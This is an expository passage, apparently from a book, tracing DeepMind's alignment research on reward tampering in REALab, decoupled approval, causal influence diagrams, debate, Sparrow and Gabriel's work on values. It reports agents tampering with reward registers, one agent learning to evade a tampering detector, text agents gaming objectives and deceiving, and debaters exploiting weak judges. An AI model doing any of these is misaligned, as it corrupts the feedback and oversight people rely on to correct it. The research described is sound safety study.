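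Kumar and colleagues admitted that pushing blocks is a very crude model of changing somebody's mind, but argued that it was enough to reveal whether a training method rewards tampering. They measured tampering by comparing the score the system wrote with the score the agent read. This comparison cannot show whether an agent was exploiting its register or had bumped into it by accident, so they recommended judging each agent against a baseline and looking at its task performance as well.

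### Decoupled approval

Some of the same researchers used REALab to test a remedy in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020), which combined two ideas. The first was to replace reward with approval, a supervisor's judgement of how good an action is overall, including its later consequences. The agent can then pick the action with the highest approval at each step, so it has no reason to spend several steps getting into a position to tamper. Approval isn't enough by itself, because an agent that can tamper immediately can still receive an inflated score for doing so and learn to do it again.

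The other idea, decoupling, deals with that. In each situation $s$ the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy $\pi$. It carries out one, $a$, in the world, asks the supervisor about the other, $k$, and learns only from the supervisor's answer.

Uesato and colleagues used a small example with two actions. The good action deserves an approval score of 1 and the bad one deserves 0, but taking the bad action adds 10 to the next score the agent receives. An ordinary agent asks about the action it takes, so it receives 1 for the good action and 10 for the bad one, and learns to take the bad one. A decoupled agent chooses which action to ask about independently of the action it takes. If it takes the bad action half the time, asking about the good action returns an average score of 1 + 5 = 6, and asking about the bad action returns 0 + 5 = 5. Both averages are inflated by 5,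 so the good action stays ahead by 1, the true difference.

The general proof has the same structure. Write $\delta(s,k)$ for the supervisor's true approval, $s'$ for the situation that follows action $a$, and $c_{s'}$ for the amount that tampering has added to the score there. The learning rule adjusts the policy's parameters to make $k$ more probable, in proportion to the score received, so the average adjustment is

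$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\delta(s,k)+c_{s'})\,\nabla\log\pi(k\mid s)\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[\delta(s,k)\,\nabla\log\pi(k\mid s)\big]+\mathbb{E}[c_{s'}]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla\log\pi(k\mid s)\big]$$

Here $\nabla$ means the direction in which a small change of the parameters raises the quantity fastest. Splitting the last term into a product of two averages is allowed only because $c_{s'}$ depends on $a$, and $a$ is independent of $k$. The last factor is zero, because the probabilities of all actions add up to 1 whatever the parameters are:

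$$\sum_k \pi(k\mid s)\,\frac{\nabla\pi(k\mid s)}{\pi(k\mid s)}=\nabla\sum_k\pi(k\mid s)=\nabla 1=0$$

The tampering term drops out, so the average adjustment is exactly what it would have been with untampered feedback. This works even if the supervisor doesn't recognise the tampering.

The proof assumes that tampering adds the same amount to the approval score whichever action the agent asks about. Uesato and colleagues thought this "too strong to hold in many real-world settings". It fails when an action raises the score specifically for itself. For example, if an assistant talks its user into liking clickbait, the user's approval rises for clickbait but not for everything else, and decoupling does not cancel that. The proof also assumes accurate approval, but decoupling may make approval harder to give because the supervisor has to judge an action whose consequences nobody sees.

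The main experiment used a REALab task called Unlock Door. Small apples in a large room are worth 1 each, and a large apple worth 10 lies behind a door that opens when the agent stands on a sensor. Collecting the large apple ends the episode, so the best plan is to gather the small apples first. An episode counted as tampering if the written and received scores ever differed by more than 10. In the table, the mean return is the true value of the apples collected.

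| How the agent learned | Episodes with tampering | Mean return |
|---|---|---|
| Reward that the agent could not touch (the ideal case) | 6% | 14.8 |
| Standard RL, reward through a register | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard RL with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, policy-gradient version | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy-gradient version | 6% | 13.7 |
| Approval, Q-learning version | 26% | 9.5 |
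| Decoupled approval, Q-learning version | 12% | 11.9 |

The 6% tampering rate in the ideal case is what to expect when agents have no incentive to tamper, presumably because of accidental knocks, and the better version of decoupled approval matched it. The largest improvement came from approval without decoupling, which cut tampering from 78% to 18% with one learning method and to 26% with the other. Agents trained that way gathered apples normally until they came across a register, threw or carried it to raise the score, and then went back to the apples. Decoupling mattered for those chance encounters, so how much it adds elsewhere depends on how often agents come across opportunities to tamper on the normal route to their goal. *MONA* (2025) later built on the same combination of short-sighted learning and an overseer's approval.

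The experiment has other limitations. A neural network that had already learned the task from the true reward gave the approval in place of a human supervisor, so the approval contained the answer to the task. Each agent trained for roughly 100 million steps, far more than a person could supervise, and the results are averages over two training runs.

The tampering detector gave the more surprising result, becoming much less reliable once an agent trained against it. The researchers trained a network to recognise tampering, and it caught every episode of tampering by a separate agent that had not trained against it. They then used the network's output as a penalty while training a new agent, and ended any episode in which the network estimated the probability of tampering at more than 50%. The new agent learned to spin between the two blocks and move each one a little at a time, and in 46%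 of episodes it tampered without setting off the detector. Uesato and colleagues concluded that detectors work best alongside a training method that gives no incentive to tamper, and that developers could also use them to decide whether to release a system.

They also left open whether an agent that behaved well under the checks in its training environment might still tamper in a new one. The Alignment Team later studied a related problem, goal misgeneralization.

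### Causal influence diagrams

Experiments such as these cover one environment at a time. Everitt and several co-authors wanted to rule out an incentive by examining a system's design before anyone trained it. They adapted influence diagrams, which analysts had long used to help people make decisions, to predict what an AI system would gain from influencing.

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, illustrated the method with a diagram of a system that recommends posts to a user. A square stands for the system's choice of posts, a diamond for the number of clicks, which it tries to maximise, and a circle for the user's opinions after reading the posts. Arrows show what affects what. One runs from posts to clicks, because some posts are more interesting than others. Another runs from posts to opinions, and a third from opinions to clicks, because what people believe affects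 what they click on. The designers want the system to choose interesting posts, but not to change people's opinions to make them click more.

To find out whether the system has an incentive to change opinions, imagine showing the user the usual post while giving them the opinions they would have had after reading some other post, $d$. If the expected number of clicks changes, the effect on opinions matters to the system. Formally, with $U$ for clicks and $X$ for opinions, the system has an instrumental control incentive on $X$ if some choice $d$ gives

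$$\mathbb{E}[U_{X_d}\mid \text{what the system observes}]\neq\mathbb{E}[U\mid \text{what the system observes}]$$

under every best policy. $U_{X_d}$ is the number of clicks when opinions respond as if the system had chosen $d$ and everything else stays as it was.

The paper proved that one can rule out the incentive without calculating any of this. A diagram allows such an incentive on $X$ if and only if its arrows lead from the decision to $X$ and from $X$ to the quantity the system maximises. If no arrows lead from posts to opinions, changing the post doesn't affect opinions, and if none lead from opinions to clicks, changing opinions doesn't affect clicks. Either way, the two sides of the formula are equal. In the recommender's diagram, arrows lead from posts through opinions to clicks, so the incentive is possible.

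A diagram can show that an incentive is absent but never that it is present, because an arrow means only that one thing can affect another, and the effect may be zero. Everitt and his co-authors had stressed this in the paper on reward tampering. So the method is better suited to proving a design safe than to predicting how a flawed design will behave.

The researchers used the test to redesign the recommender. They proposed rewarding the system for the clicks predicted by a separate model, trained on the user's original preferences, rather than for actual clicks. Changes in the user's opinions then no longer affect the reward, but the system still has an incentive to pick posts that the user would originally have liked. This works only if the predictions leave out the effect of earlier posts, which designers might achieve by training the prediction model on posts offered one at a time.

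The same paper applied the diagrams to fairness. In its example, a hypothetical university predicts applicants' grades from their gender and high school, and race affects which school a student attended. The diagram shows that an accurate predictor has an incentive to respond to race through the school, but none to respond to gender, which carries no information about grades in this case. Removing the school from the inputs removes the incentive. Agent-safety researchers wrote this technical paper, and it dealt with the kind of harm to particular groups that concerned DeepMind's ethics researchers.

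Everitt and colleagues describe several limits of the method. The designer has to know the causal relationships, the results don't show which of two incentives is stronger, and the diagrams are poorly suited to relationships that change. Their theorems also describe the best possible policy for an objective, but a real learning algorithm may learn a different one.

Decoupled approval had a problem that an analysis of the objective alone would have missed. In the Q-learning version, the agent keeps a running estimate of each action's value, and these estimates can come to favour tampering even though asking about an action cannot cause tampering. The policy drifts during training, and when it favours tampering, the agent both tampers often and asks about tampering often. Questions about tampering therefore tend to arrive when the score is inflated, which raises the estimated value of tampering.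 The fix is to give more weight to answers about actions that the agent rarely asks about. Uesato and colleagues ran each version 100 times in the two-action example, with the same feedback for both. With the fix, 98% of runs preferred the good action more than 80% of the time, compared with 15% without it.

### Side effects and hypothetical behaviour

In other projects, researchers studied how an agent could respect wishes that nobody had put into the reward. In one of the gridworlds, a box is in the agent's way. The short route to the goal pushes the box into a corner, where it can't be retrieved, and a longer route leaves it movable. The visible reward doesn't depend on where the box ends up, but the hidden score drops by 10 points if the box is in the corner.

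Listing everything an agent should leave alone is impractical, so researchers looked for a general rule. One natural rule penalises any difference from what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. But if doing nothing would have turned out badly, the agent may avoid its task, or do it and then undo the result. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020), by a group that included Krakovna, proposed an extra reward for remaining able to carry out other tasks later. Pushing a box into a corner makes some future tasks impossible, so the agent has a reason to take a longer route that avoids this, even without a rule about boxes. The method also avoids giving the agent an incentive to interfere with changes it did not cause. The group had not yet applied the method to more complex agents and environments, and someone still has to choose which future tasks count.

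Another difficulty is that an agent that learns from its mistakes has to make them first. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (2019) addressed this with a method called ReQueST. Its first author, Reddy, did the work as an intern at DeepMind. A network learns from recorded data how the environment responds to actions, and generates imaginary sequences of behaviour. A person labels these with rewards, and another network learns to predict the labels. An agent acts on the predicted rewards only after these steps, so a person can mark a car crash as bad before any agent has crashed a car. A later project with Matthew Rahtz, *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (2022), pursued safe learning from human feedback in three-dimensional worlds. In both ReQueST and decoupled approval, the person judges behaviour that the agent has not carried out.

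### Whether toy environments build in their own failures

A sceptic can object that these results are unsurprising, because researchers who reward an agent for one thing and score it on another have built in the failure they report. Leike and colleagues partly agreed about the gridworlds. They expected standard agents to fail where the reward and the hidden score differed, since those agents had no mechanism for dealing with the difference. They also accepted that testing an agent on a score it never sees could seem unfair. They replied that designers of real, safety-critical systems will often write a reward that leaves something out, and that some algorithms can find the right behaviour even so.

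Kumar and colleagues objected that, without some other source of information, it is unclear how an agent trained to maximise one reward should learn to maximise a different one. In REALab the agent's designer therefore knows the true reward and may send any kind of feedback, including demonstrations, as long as it passes through objects that the agent can disturb. They also wanted tampering to result from the ordinary physics of the world, as when an agent pushes a register with another object, rather than from a rule added to produce it.

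In the researchers' tasks, an agent could collect every apple without learning that the registers existed. When the registers were too far from the apples, the agent never discovered that it could move them, so the researchers adjusted the distance until tampering was neither too hard nor too easy to find. The 78% in the Unlock Door experiment shows that standard RL learns to tamper when tampering is easy enough to discover, but it is therefore weak evidence of how often tampering would happen in practice.

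Kumar and colleagues claimed no more than this for REALab, which they called a "valid but incomplete unit test", a unit test being a small check on one part of a program. A method that fails the test should not be used in the real world, and one that passes may still fail there, because there are many more ways to tamper. This reasoning is sound within its limits, but it is a better reply to the charge of circularity for some results than for others. A reward-maximising agent was almost certain to seize a movable reward, but the agent's way round the detector and the flaw in the uncorrected Q-learning version were less predictable. The Lego block and the grasping hand are the best evidence against the charge, because the people who built those tasks were trying to make robots work.

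The toy worlds could not give a reason to think that tampering would come naturally to a useful system. Kumar and colleagues discussed this in terms of coupling, which is how far the feedback mechanism overlaps with the things an agent must handle to do its job. Their paper was about pushing blocks, but its running example was a personal assistant. A robot that moves boxes in a fenced-off area may never learn anything about the people who rate it. An assistant that talks to its user has to learn how the user reacts, and the same knowledge would let it influence the user's ratings. They therefore judged tampering harder to avoid when a task requires conversation with the supervisor than when it involves only inanimate objects.

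## The case for working on language models

Irving chose to work on conversation in spite of the risk of tampering, because he thought nobody could align a powerful system without it.

### "Language plus X"

Irving argued to Filan in July 2022 that a system that does what people want has to find out what they want, and people mostly explain this in words. They may also need to talk a task over before they know what they should want, so the system has to be able to discuss the difficult points with them. Aligning a system in any domain therefore takes work on language as well as on the domain, which Irving called "language plus X". A team building household robots would have to solve the problems of talking to people as well as those of robotics, while a team that chose language as its domain would have only the first set.

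The Gopher paper, *Scaling Language Models*, gives a similar reason for building a large language model, and calls the development of safe AI "a central motivation". It makes a slightly narrower claim than Irving's, that machines must be able to discuss things with people to do what people want in subtle cases.

The narrower claim, that language helps people supervise some tasks, is easier to defend. Judges taught the simulated robot to do a backflip without using words. But in the grasping task, one sentence from a critic about where the hand was could have corrected the judges' mistake.

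A weakness of Irving's argument is that it is based on the number of problems and leaves out how hard they are. If the REALab researchers were right about conversation and tampering, the team had chosen the case where the system has the most influence over its own feedback. That choice makes sense if every powerful system will end up talking to people, as Irving believed. A researcher who doubts this has good reason to start in a simulated world of apples and movable blocks.

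In *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021), Irving, Kenton and their colleagues had also answered the objection that a text predictor is too passive to be dangerous. They argued that producing text is a way of acting, so a system that only produces text can still fail in the ways agents do. It can game its objective, as a negotiating agent did in an earlier experiment by other researchers. That agent was rewarded for successful deals and not penalized for unintelligible language, so it developed a way of negotiating that people could not understand. A text-only system can also deceive. By the paper's definition, this happens when a person takes a signal to mean that something false is true, responds in a way that would be appropriate if it were true, and thereby benefits the system, for example by raising its reward. The definition doesn't mention intent, so researchers can look for deception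 without first deciding whether a neural network has intentions. A capable system might also persuade someone to connect it to the internet or to machinery, so its restriction to text might not last. Kenton and colleagues still thought that a text-only system was arguably safer than one that acts physically, and they gave this as a reason to align language agents first.

### A plan in three parts

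In DeepMind's May 2022 hiring notice, Shah and Irving set out the Scalable Alignment Team's plan. It started from what they called the default approach, in which developers train a model to predict text and then tune it on people's judgements of its output. They saw three ways this could go wrong. The judges might miss a subtle error, reason badly or lack context. The model might give a good answer for a bad reason that nobody can see. A model that reasons well in training might still fail in a new situation.

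In a 2026 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Irving gave an example of a failure in a new situation. His team had trained the dialogue system Sparrow mostly on factual questions, and it had become fairly good at avoiding racist statements. The team then trained it on some poetry. Sparrow still answered factual questions without racism, but Irving said it was "very happy to write incredibly horrible poetry about racism".

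The plan had a remedy for each problem:

1. **Help people supervise.** Experts and other people advise the judges, and the model itself cites evidence, explains its reasoning and argues against its own mistakes.
2. **Make explanations match the real reasoning.** Developers get the model to reason openly, or they find ways to recover the reasoning from inside the network.
3. **Search for rare failures.** People or other models deliberately try to make the model misbehave, which is known as red teaming.

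Shah and Irving argued that none of these was enough without the others. Suppose a hospital asks a model which of two drugs to buy, and the model has read every published trial. If the hospital only helps its judges, the model may pick a drug because its name comes up more often, then write a persuasive case that cites real trials. The judges would be checking an argument that had nothing to do with the choice, a problem Shah and Irving called rationalization.

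If the hospital only makes sure that the explanation is the true one, the judges may receive more than they can read. Shah and Irving thought that a strong model's full reasoning might take terabytes even after compression. If the hospital does both but never searches for failures, it may approve a model that gives sound advice in every ordinary case and dangerous advice about one rare combination of drugs.

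Red teaming can't replace the other two either. Testers can produce a million unusual questions, but they still have to know which answers are bad, and a well-written recommendation based on a bad reason looks the same as one based on a good reason.

Irving told Filan that he mostly worked on helping people supervise models. He assumed that somebody could get models to make a roughly honest attempt to explain themselves, and tried to design an exchange that would still work when the human judge made mistakes. He said *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a document by Paul Christiano, addressed the other side of the problem, which was getting models to report what they know. If only Christiano's side were solved, Irving said, models could tell people basic things truthfully but couldn't explain a conclusion drawn from 100 terabytes of data.

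### How debate fits the plan

Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei had proposed debate at OpenAI in 2018. Two AI systems argue about an answer in front of a human judge, who picks the winner, and one side's gain is the other's loss. Shah and Irving described it using a tree of every debate the two systems could have. If a debater can say 20 things at each turn and a debate lasts ten turns, the tree has 20¹⁰ complete debates, about ten trillion. The judge reads one of them, and the designers want it to lead to the same verdict as a study of the whole tree.

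With perfect debaters, it does. Give a finished debate a value of 1 if the judge sides with the first debater and 0 if not. An unfinished debate $s$ then has the value

$$V(s)=\begin{cases}\max_r V(s,r) & \text{if the first debater speaks next}\\ \min_r V(s,r) & \text{if the second debater speaks next}\end{cases}$$

where $r$ is one of the possible replies. Working backwards from the finished debates gives a value for the opening question that takes account of every objection and every answer to it. Two perfect debaters always reach this value, just as two perfect chess players always reach the result that the position deserves. The judge has to follow only ten statements.

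Kenton and colleagues cited a result from complexity theory that makes debate's advantage precise. Suppose a judge can do only an amount of checking that stays manageable as the problem grows. By rewarding a single system, the judge can train it to solve problems in the class NP, in which a correct answer comes with a proof short enough to check. With debate, the judge can train systems to solve problems in PSPACE, a class that computer scientists believe is much larger. It includes questions such as who wins certain board games if both sides play perfectly.

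The argument for debate depends on perfect play and on a judge who reaches the right verdict. Kenton and colleagues wrote that debate rests on the assumption that lying is harder than refuting a lie. They admitted that debate rewards whatever convinces the judge, and that a simple lie is sometimes more convincing than a complicated truth. They still hoped that what people find convincing would tend to be true.

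The plan centred on debate because an opponent can help with all three jobs. It helps the judge by pointing out mistakes. It may expose invented explanations, which discourages the other side from inventing them but doesn't guarantee that it won't. It also looks for failures, especially in a version with cross-examination, where one debater can ask what the other would have said in different circumstances. Shah and Irving expected the three parts to blur together in practice. They thought debate was best understood as the idea that "agents should critique themselves", which leaves room for many designs.

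By 2022 Irving had dropped the silent judge from the original design. He told Filan that a judge obviously needs to ask questions and to say what they currently think, in case they have misunderstood. He expected debaters trying to win to learn to ask for the judge's opinion while they could still change tactics. Filan worried that this would teach the debaters how to manipulate their judge. Irving replied that he wouldn't feel safe with a malicious debater whose only handicap was a poor understanding of the human, so the game had to make honesty the winning strategy. That standard is reasonable, but it leaves no other safeguard if the game is flawed.

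The team and its collaborators built several pieces of the plan:

- Gopher was the raw material, a model capable enough to follow human discussion and so to take part in schemes such as debate.
- For the search for failures, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, used Gopher to write half a million questions for a chatbot version of itself, and a classifier marked 18,444 of the replies as offensive.
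- To help people check facts, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, trained GopherCite to attach a word-for-word quotation to each answer, which also gives a debate a checkable fact to end on.
- Sparrow, which Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) described in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, made supervision easier by asking people about one specific rule at a time, and it broke the rule in 8% of the conversations in which they tried to make it do so.

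None of this work ensured that a model's explanations matched its actual reasoning. Menick and colleagues wrote that their method did not try to guarantee that a quotation described why the model had given its answer.

Glaese and colleagues also printed an edited discussion among themselves, which gives some support to debates of more than one turn. Although they were specialists judging a short conversation, their first verdict was wrong. A user had asked Sparrow for help finding a boyfriend and then said they wanted someone kind, like Sparrow. Sparrow replied that it was "clearly not a male". One researcher objected that Sparrow had assumed the user was a woman. Another pointed out that it hadn't, and the first agreed. Then someone else noticed a different flaw, that Sparrow had failed to make clear that it has no gender.

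The early experiments they cited gave mixed results. In one, model-written critiques helped people notice flaws in summaries. In another, people who read explanations were no more accurate than before.

### An experiment that disappointed

All of this depended on human judgement, which is slow and expensive. *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (Gleave and Irving, 2022) estimated that 100,000 comparisons between summaries, at five minutes each, would take one person more than four years of full-time work. If researchers could measure a reward model's uncertainty, they could ask people only the most useful questions. A finished system could also decline to answer when its uncertainty was high.

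Researchers want to choose questions whose answers will reduce their uncertainty. Some uncertainty can't be reduced this way, and Irving explained the difference to Filan with a coin. Before the toss, the chance of heads is 50%, and no practical amount of further information will improve the prediction. Once the coin has landed under someone's hand, the chance is still 50% for anyone who hasn't seen it, but one look settles the matter. If people disagree about two summaries as a matter of taste, asking one more person is like tossing the coin again.

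Gleave and Irving used the usual method of comparing an ensemble of tuned copies of a model. They copied a small Gopher-type language model, with 417 million parameters in the main experiment, gave each copy a new random final layer, and tuned each on its own random selection of people's choices between summaries. They then used the ensemble to select 4,096 of almost 93,000 comparisons of Reddit post summaries to train on. At each step, they drew 16 random candidates and kept the one that looked most informative. They tried three measures of informativeness, including how much the copies disagreed, but none was significantly better than choosing at random.

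To find out why, they replaced the human judges with a reward model trained on the full set of comparisons. Because they knew the exact probability this artificial judge gave each choice, they could measure the ensemble's error on each pair and compare it with how much the members disagreed. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that disagreement ordered the errors perfectly, and 0 would mean that the two were unrelated. It was 0.25 with three copies and 0.36 with 42, in the best case. Even at 0.36, disagreement explained only about 13% of the variation in error (0.36 squared).

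Gleave and Irving suspected that the copies were too alike because they had all started from the same model. Tuning needs little data because the result stays close to the original, but this also means the copies tend to make the same mistakes. The 2017 project that produced the backflip had also used an ensemble to choose its questions, which saved human effort in about three quarters of the game and robot tasks. Its reward models had not started from a shared language model. So a method that had often helped with RL agents failed on language models, probably because of the pretraining that made language models useful.

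The evidence for this explanation is incomplete. Gleave and Irving tested only summaries, and they acknowledged that random choice may be hard to beat on that task. Irving told Filan that he couldn't confidently rule out other causes, and that he and Gleave had spent much of the project working out the right definitions. They suggested training several separate language models, which is expensive for a lab that has put its resources into one. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) avoids this expense by leaving a single language model unchanged and training several small networks on top of it, but these networks share even more than Gleave and Irving's copies did.

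### Does safety work on language models speed up AI?

Filan suggested that Irving's research was close to ordinary work on making models more capable, and might make the problem worse. Irving mostly agreed. His methods use a weak signal from people to train a system to do powerful things, which is useful to anyone who wants a powerful system.

His defence was that relative speed is what matters. As systems get stronger, he wanted humanity to keep pace in understanding what they are doing and why. He did not think work on honest explanations alone could achieve this, because an honest system still needs a way to explain a conclusion too complicated for a person to check. So he felt forced into work that had "capability gains attached to it".

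The reply succeeds only if the work speeds up oversight more than it speeds up capabilities, and Irving had no measurement of either. He could fairly have added that DeepMind's safety researchers were probably contributing little that the world would not have had anyway, because OpenAI was well ahead on language models and was already tuning them with human feedback. However, every lab that is behind can make the same argument, and together those labs still speed up the race. The reply is a fair defence of red teaming, which mainly finds faults, but a weak defence of Gopher, which was an advance in capability that also had a safety purpose.

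Irving's later view counts against the hope that oversight would keep pace. In 2026, 80,000 Hours asked him when the right time to slow down would be, and he answered "Now." He said that none of the oversight methods in use definitely works at scale. According to *London Alignment Workshop 2026*, an account of a meeting of more than 200 researchers, policymakers and industry experts, capabilities are advancing faster than the institutions and standards needed to oversee them. This does not prove that the Scalable Alignment Team made things worse, since other companies would have pushed ahead without it. But the condition Irving set for his work to be worthwhile has not been met so far.

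### What became of debate

Irving continued to work on debate at the AI Safety Institute, now called the AI Security Institute. In *UK AISI Alignment Team*, Hilton (2025) named scalable oversight as the initial focus of the institute's alignment researchers. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), which Irving co-authored, outlined how developers might use debate in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. Irving has since co-founded Resolution, a research organisation that works on aligning superintelligence.

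The main theoretical difficulty emerged in OpenAI's experiments with human participants, which Irving described to 80,000 Hours. Beth Barnes had people debate physics problems in front of a judge who didn't know the answers. A dishonest debater could win with what researchers call an obfuscated argument, a long, plausible argument containing a mistake that neither debater could find. The honest debater could only say that there was probably a flaw somewhere, and the dishonest one could reply that a real flaw would be easy to point out. Such arguments break the assumption that lying is harder than refuting a lie, because a winning reply exists but the honest debater isn't strong enough to find it.

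*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) says a newer design, prover-estimator debate, has made progress on this problem, and still describes debate as one of the main approaches to scalable oversight. In 2026, Irving thought there was no good solution yet.

The experimental evidence has improved, but it is uneven. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper that Shah co-wrote, reports the experiment closest to the original idea. One model solved a competition-style mathematics problem as Alice, then criticised the solution as Bob. A weaker model acted as judge, voting eight times on whether Alice's answer was right. Alice's reward was the share of votes in her favour, and Bob received the rest. The researchers compared this with training Alice on the judge's votes without a critic.

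Without Bob, Alice soon learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so her reward rose while her accuracy fell. With Bob, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and Alice kept her gains. Her best accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the researchers trained her on the true answers. Debate therefore recovered about 45% of the accuracy lost to the judge's weakness. It also made the model better at mathematics, the kind of double effect Filan had asked about.

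The game worked only after the researchers restricted it. In early runs Bob won almost every time by writing longer and longer critiques, because the judge favoured length. This was specification gaming, which the method was supposed to contain. Limiting critiques to 150 words stopped it, but also kept Bob from making some points clearly. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues concluded that a debater will probably learn to exploit its judge unless the designers take steps to prevent it.

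Their judge was a model, whereas Irving planned for people to judge. Earlier studies had found that debate helped judges when skilled humans argued but not when GPT-4 did. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that debate made human judges more accurate, while weaker models gained little in most settings and sometimes got worse. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) disputes that people are reliable enough to judge. Irving himself doubted the debaters in 2026, saying that people can argue for hours but that models' accuracy drops sharply after a couple of turns of reasoning back and forth.

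## The case for starting from ethics and present harms

Most of the supervision methods that DeepMind's safety researchers developed ended with a person judging a model's answer. The lab's ethics researchers worried that this person could overlook other people's differing standards and harm to people outside the conversation.

### The Ethics and Society unit

DeepMind launched its Ethics & Society unit on 3 October 2017. Its co-leads, Legassick and Harding, wrote in *Why we launched DeepMind Ethics & Society* (2017) that it would help technologists put ethics into practice and help society anticipate and direct the effects of AI. They cited Julia Angwin's study of racism in criminal-justice algorithms as an example of the field they were joining, so harms from systems already in use were part of the plan from the first day. Long-term risk also had a place, as International Business Times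 reported that the people involved at the start included someone known for work on existential risk and superintelligence.

The unit began with eight full-time researchers, six outside fellows and nine partner institutions, according to Quartz's *DeepMind now has two ethics groups, but one of them is still secret* (2017). It planned to have 25 staff within a year and promised to publish all its research. Quartz saw no sign that the unit would examine DeepMind's own work.

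Other bodies reviewed DeepMind's work, so the researchers in Ethics and Society could publish an argument against a kind of project but had no known power to stop one. DeepMind had a secretive internal ethics board, which co-founder Mustafa Suleyman said dealt with AGI, a problem he placed 10 to 30 years away. A separate panel of nine outside experts reviewed the lab's work with Britain's National Health Service, where a *New Scientist* investigation had found that DeepMind had access to patient data on a "legally inappropriate" basis.

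It is difficult to trace who led the unit after that. *AI for everyone*, a DeepMind podcast episode from 2020 or earlier, still lists Harding, formerly Google's head of security policy in Europe, as co-lead. She then became global head of a Policy and Partnerships team. *Verity Harding*, a profile from Jesus College, Cambridge, describes that team as a research and engagement unit she had founded to explore AI's real-world impacts. This is nearly the same as what she and Legassick had written about Ethics and Society. Most likely, the policy work and the research separated.

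The researchers' profiles fit this. William Isaac's Social Science Research Council profile lists him, a political scientist, on the Ethics and Society Team. Later profiles use a different name. Iason Gabriel's MINT Lab profile lists him on the Ethics Research Team, and Isaac's GovAI profile lists him as head of ethics research. None of the profiles gives a date for the change. Legassick was still writing with the group in 2021.

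### Gabriel on values and alignment

Gabriel, a political philosopher, had taught at Oxford and worked for the United Nations in Lebanon and Sudan. DeepMind hired him in 2017 (Baird, 2026, *'There's this deep mystery of what, actually, is this thing?'*, a profile for the *Guardian*). *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) attacked what he called the "simple thesis", the idea that engineers can first solve the technical problem of alignment and then load in whatever values they like. Leike and colleagues had relied on something close to it in 2018, when they set aside the question of whose preferences an agent should follow.

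Gabriel's doubt came from RL's single aim of maximising reward. Act utilitarianism has the same structure, because it defines the right action as the one that produces the most happiness. So RL may be a better fit for theories that judge actions by their results than for theories built on rights, which forbid certain acts even when the results would be good.

Suppose a designer wants a debt-collecting agent never to threaten anyone, and deducts 100 points for each threat. If a threat brings in repayments worth 150 points, the agent gains 50 points by making it. A bigger penalty only raises the repayment needed to make a threat worthwhile. An infinite penalty works as a ban, but if every phone call carries some tiny chance of sounding like a threat, the agent stops making calls. Gabriel discussed a better technique, which maximises reward subject to separate limits, but designers have to specify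 the limits fully in advance and the agent tends to respect them only approximately.

The link between RL and utilitarianism is looser than this suggests, because a reward can attach to an act as well as to its results. For example, under the approval method that Uesato and colleagues tested, a supervisor could give every threat a low rating regardless of the money. Gabriel claimed only that it "seems possible" that the methods used to build AI systems limit which values they can be given. That casts doubt on the simple thesis but doesn't refute it, and he still thought that keeping systems open to many values was worth aiming for.

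His other argument against the thesis is stronger. Somebody still has to choose values even if a system learns them from human behaviour, which some researchers hoped would avoid that choice. Somebody must decide whose behaviour counts and whether to leave out people who are plainly cruel. Even a perfect record of people's behaviour would not settle how they ought to behave. The same problem arises in RLHF, where contractors rank answers.

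Gabriel then distinguished six things that an AI system could align with. The table applies them to a hypothetical gambler who tells a financial assistant to move all his money to a betting site.

| What the system follows | What it does for the gambler | Gabriel's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Moves everything, including the rent | Too literal, like the gift that turned all King Midas touched to gold |
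| Expressed intentions | Moves his spare money, since he didn't mean the rent | People can intend foolish or harmful things |
| Revealed preferences | Sees that he bets every night and tops up the account unasked | Behaviour can reflect addiction, malice or low expectations, and many different goals fit the same behaviour |
| Informed preferences | Does what he would want if he knew the odds and reasoned well | A well-informed person can still want to hurt themselves or others |
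| Interests | Keeps the money where it does him most good | What is good for one person may wrong another |
| Values | Also considers what he owes his family, and how far it may overrule him | People disagree about values, and somebody has to choose them |

Gabriel preferred the last target, in the form of principles that let people give their own directions within moral limits. Following the philosopher John Rawls, he looked for principles that people with different beliefs could accept as fair. He did not think the next step was to discover the true moral theory, because even someone who found it could not convince everyone else by evidence and reasoning, and building it into a powerful technology would mean imposing it on people who did not accept it. He considered three ways of finding fair principles.

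One approach is to look for principles that people already share, even if their reasons differ. Human rights are the best candidate, since some people support them because they believe life is sacred and others because they promote welfare. However, the most widely supported rights are mostly prohibitions, and they were written for governments. Codes of AI ethics are a less promising source. A survey of 84 codes found that they tended to use the same words, such as fairness and transparency, with different meanings. Companies had written the largest share, and Africa and South America were poorly represented.

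Another approach is Rawls's veil of ignorance, which asks what people would choose if they didn't know their own beliefs or place in society. Gabriel thought they would want AI to be safe and open to human control. They might also refuse to call it aligned until it benefited the world's worst-off people.

The third is to combine people's views, by voting or by calculation, but this has a known mathematical obstacle. Suppose three equal groups rank three rules for an assistant. The first group prefers A to B to C, the second prefers B to C to A, and the third prefers C to A to B. Two thirds of people then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A, so each rule loses to another by a majority. Gabriel still valued voting because it gives a decision legitimacy that a philosopher's argument can't.

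Gabriel did not choose between the three, and an engineer could not have turned his paper into a training objective. But he showed that the question Leike and colleagues set aside would come up at every stage of the work. They seem to have taken this well, since he thanked Leike, Victoria Krakovna, Tom Everitt, Ramana Kumar and several other safety researchers for their advice.

### Power and history

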